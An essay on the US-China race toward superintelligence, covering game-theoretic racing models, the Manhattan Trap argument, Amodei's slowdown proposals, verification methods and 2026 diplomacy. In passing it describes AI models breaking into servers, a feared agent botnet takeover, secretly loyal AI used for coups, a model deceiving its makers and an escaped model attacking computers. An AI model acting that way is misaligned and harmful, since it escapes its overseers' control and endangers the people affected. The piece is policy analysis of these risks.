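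This supports the common argument that a big lead gives the leader time to be careful. But halving the enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. Convincing Washington that a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction raises enmity, which makes an American disaster more likely even if the warning is accurate.

American companies are also racing each other. Export controls could widen the American lead over China without giving Anthropic any more time before OpenAI or Google catches up. These companies presumably prefer an American competitor's success to a disaster, so their enmity (*e*) is lower. But even if *e* were 0.1, a lead of 0.05 would leave a 50% risk of disaster.

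In the model, a team chooses its safety level once and knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, so the percentages are not forecasts. Real developers can change course after a frightening incident, and they disagree about how much safety work they need. If precautions slow developers as little as Astral Codex Ten argues, a small lead might leave enough time for most of them.

### The Manhattan Trap

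The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be self-defeating. They describe three dangers.

The first danger of racing for an American lead is war. If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. Washington could try to keep its own project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no time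 for caution.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Superintelligence could defeat every army only if it improved very quickly, because otherwise other countries would catch up. That speed would leave less time to learn how to control it, and losing control of an AI that powerful would be terrible.

The third is that the few people who controlled such AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

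Supporters of racing can reply that the United States' lead would give it time to be cautious. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on the safety of today's models could greatly reduce the risk. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be just about long enough for that, but a lead of several months would not. Once the United States had used up its lead, it would also face the same problem with no lead left.

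A large lead also makes the first danger worse, since a gap wide enough to let American companies relax might also alarm China. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if superintelligence turns out not to be decisive, because China would then have less reason to attack and losing control might be less catastrophic. But the United States would also have less reason to race.

### Would each side hold back if the other did?

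Katzke and Futerman think countries in this position face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even fairly poor inspections could keep an agreement going.

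The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. A government confident of controlling its AI might value racing alone at 9, and would then need to be more than 50% sure that the other side would slow down before doing so itself. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off if neither did.

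In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether an agreement could hold depends partly on enmity, which is how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. If two teams know nothing about either's skill and enmity is 1, agreeing on complete safety would double each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, but each could do better still by cheating slightly. If enmity is 0.5, neither would gain from cheating.

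Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could decide to race. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. An agreement would change this if it brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10%, which is much easier than ruling out cheating entirely.

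### Whether American control would be better

In its May paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. The best argument for preferring American control is that Americans can remove their leaders. Judges can also block a president's orders, and journalists can publish what officials want to hide. In China, nobody outside the Party can reliably do any of this.

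These protections have worked slowly and incompletely. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years. After Edward Snowden gave journalists documents about this in 2013, an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015. But American agencies still buy location data and other personal information from commercial brokers, including data they might otherwise need a warrant to get. AI could make such data much more useful. If China could read everything its people say for about $550 million a year, doing the same to Americans would cost about $130 million a year at the same prices.

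AI could also help someone remove the protections. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that a small group could use it to seize power even in an established democracy. Today, anyone planning a coup needs the help of many soldiers and officials. AI could replace them in three ways:

- a head of state could build an army and civil service of AI systems that were openly loyal to him
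- a company or official could secretly train AI to serve them, and wait until the government depended on it
- a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want government AI to obey the law rather than any one person, outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems.

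Those measures are hard to combine with a secret national project. Merging the American laboratories would leave fewer teams in the race and could make their models harder to steal, but it would also give a few people sole access to the most powerful AI, with less scrutiny from courts and the press. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would be very unlikely to survive if the government built superintelligence quickly and in secret, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

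### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 raised these questions about much weaker AI. The US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the punishment.

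Officials can reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government may do, and the department said it had no plans for illegal surveillance. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law lets agencies buy so much data and was written before machines could read all of it.

An American company could at least refuse the government publicly and challenge it in court, which would be very difficult in China. This protection was narrow, though, because another supplier could accept the terms Anthropic rejected. The dispute also didn't end cooperation. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Anthropic and other companies still supply much of the advanced AI the US government is adopting.

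By June, Amodei had suggested a legal ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found that his essay presented the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. That seems fair, since Amodei wants the US government to stay ahead of China but also wants to prevent it from using some of his technology on its own citizens.

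### How much worse a Chinese-led future would be

Most Western writers on AI risk assume that a Chinese-led future would be worse, but some have begun to debate how much worse. One argument for a smaller difference is that a Chinese government nobody could overthrow might relax its control, and that superintelligence could help it avoid economic disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward. Ordinary people might then live quite well. The usual reply is that secure dictatorships have seldom given up much control, and that a comfortable life under rulers nobody can remove would still waste most of the future's potential. Open societies have been better at noticing their own moral mistakes, such as slavery, and a permanent government might never correct its own.

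A second argument is that the Party's obsession with control could make it more careful with AI. Supporters point out that Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington agreed to sell them, and that Chinese courts have stopped companies from firing workers to replace them with AI. The evidence is ambiguous, because a government planning for a long race might also refuse foreign chips to help its own chip industry. Chinese officials also have strong reasons to hide bad news. An engineer who noticed that a model was deceiving its makers would have to tell superiors who might not want to know, and could go to prison for telling the public.

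Sceptics also doubt that American leaders would share the benefits of superintelligence fairly. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues, against Amodei, that authoritarian rule at home does not show that a country threatens others. This is logically correct, and democracies have started plenty of wars. But the Party claims Taiwan, and a government without elections or a free press has fewer people to stop it from using a great military advantage.

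The worse a Chinese-led future would be, the more risk is worth accepting to prevent it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best future is worth 1, an American-led future 0.8, and an AI catastrophe or nuclear war 0. Without a race, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if the world avoids one, the United States has a 70% chance of leading. Racing raises that chance to 90%. If a Chinese-led future is worth 0.2, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a Chinese-led future is worth 0.6, the limit is about 5 points. Someone can therefore strongly prefer American leadership and still think that racing is too dangerous.

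### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

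He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on their premises in a similar way.
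2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Leicht and Singer add that the companies would have to decide what counts as slowing down. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into developing new ones, or how they divide their resources between research and serving customers. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

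In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of frontier AI development. He reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety and keep its export controls.

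### What the critics say

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition pushes companies towards recklessness but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Using outside evaluators answers part of this objection, because they don't have to take Anthropic's word. It would also help if governments chose the evaluators and could punish companies that broke the rules.

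Chinese critics focus on the export controls. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which draws on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang calling Amodei's proposals biased and contradictory. Liu Shaoshan, of a robotics institute in Shenzhen, thought Anthropic might want to hold back the Chinese open models that compete with its own. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger.

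Amodei can answer that the controls preserve the American lead if talks fail, and that the United States will have lost little if they succeed. But the controls also make the talks less attractive to China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to work at half their previous speed. The gap between their models stays the same, but China needs a year to reach the current American level. A shared slowdown would therefore keep China in second place for longer, and the controls would make it harder for China to catch up later. To agree, China would have to believe that uncontrolled AI is a serious danger, or get something in return. For example, Washington could offer chips with built-in monitoring in exchange for inspections.

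Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for rules that apply beyond democratic countries. It proposes a process at the United Nations General Assembly on how to verify limits on advanced AI, and eventually a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would seem fairer to countries outside a coalition of democracies, but the United States and China would both have to let it inspect their best laboratories.

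Singer thinks Beijing's refusal to slow down reflects its rivalry with Washington more than a settled view of AI, and that it could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### How each country could check on the other

A slowdown would work only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* explains.

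Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence. Satellites can find large data centres and measure the heat they give off. Records of chip sales show roughly how much computing power a country has. Monitoring equipment in the chips could report how many of them work together on one task. A company could save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors could repeat short stretches and check that the results matched. Whistleblowers and spies might reveal activity that the technical methods missed.

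Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, found that many arms control efforts fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later concluded that agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and when a country doesn't use it throughout its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on superintelligence before it existed. But they admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to find.

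Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The AI agents that companies sell to programmers also do AI research, on the same kinds of chips. An inspector can't easily tell whether a busy data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Evaluators embedded in the companies could tell, but it is hard to imagine China letting Americans read the internal messages of its leading companies, or the reverse. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for better tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

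Verification also gets harder as AI progress speeds up. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They have a 93% chance of finding it in time if it needs a year to gain a dangerous advantage, but only a 36% chance if it needs two months. Governments would therefore find it much easier to enforce a slowdown agreed before an intelligence explosion than one agreed during it.

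### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have taken much smaller steps than Amodei wants. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever China's State Council wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new name, though the Chinese text didn't use it.

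A hotline between Washington and Beijing could help in some of the crises that worry researchers who study AI and war. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But Beijing might not believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A hotline also doesn't limit what either country can build.

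The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to launching a swarm of drones without supervising them afterward, and neither country has offered a way to check compliance.

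Washington had meanwhile tightened its restrictions on AI chips again. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new controls among the things that could end the improvement in relations. Others, in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought Trump had gained little from three summits with Xi in one year, while Xi had strengthened his global position.

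So far the talks have produced a way to discuss accidents and, by Bessent's account, a promise about weapons. That is much less than a slowdown, but small agreements can come before larger ones. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. If AI is improving as fast as Amodei thinks, the United States and China may have less time than that to agree on a slowdown.

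### If China gets there first anyway

The United States could lose a race to superintelligence, and a shared slowdown could fail if China cheated or found a better method. In case China gets there first, CNAS advises being ready to steal or reverse-engineer a Chinese AGI. This would work only if China's lead were not immediately decisive. An AGI lead probably would not be, but that is less certain for superintelligence.

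Preparing to steal Chinese AI could also help or harm a slowdown agreement. American spies inside Chinese laboratories could tell Washington whether Beijing was keeping its promises, which might allow an agreement that inspectors alone could not support. But if Beijing found the spies, it might conclude that the United States was using the slowdown to steal Chinese secrets and catch up, or to prepare an attack. Defensive preparations, such as fixing software flaws, protecting nuclear command systems and making power grids easier to repair, are less likely to cause alarm. They would also help if the danger came from an American company's AI.
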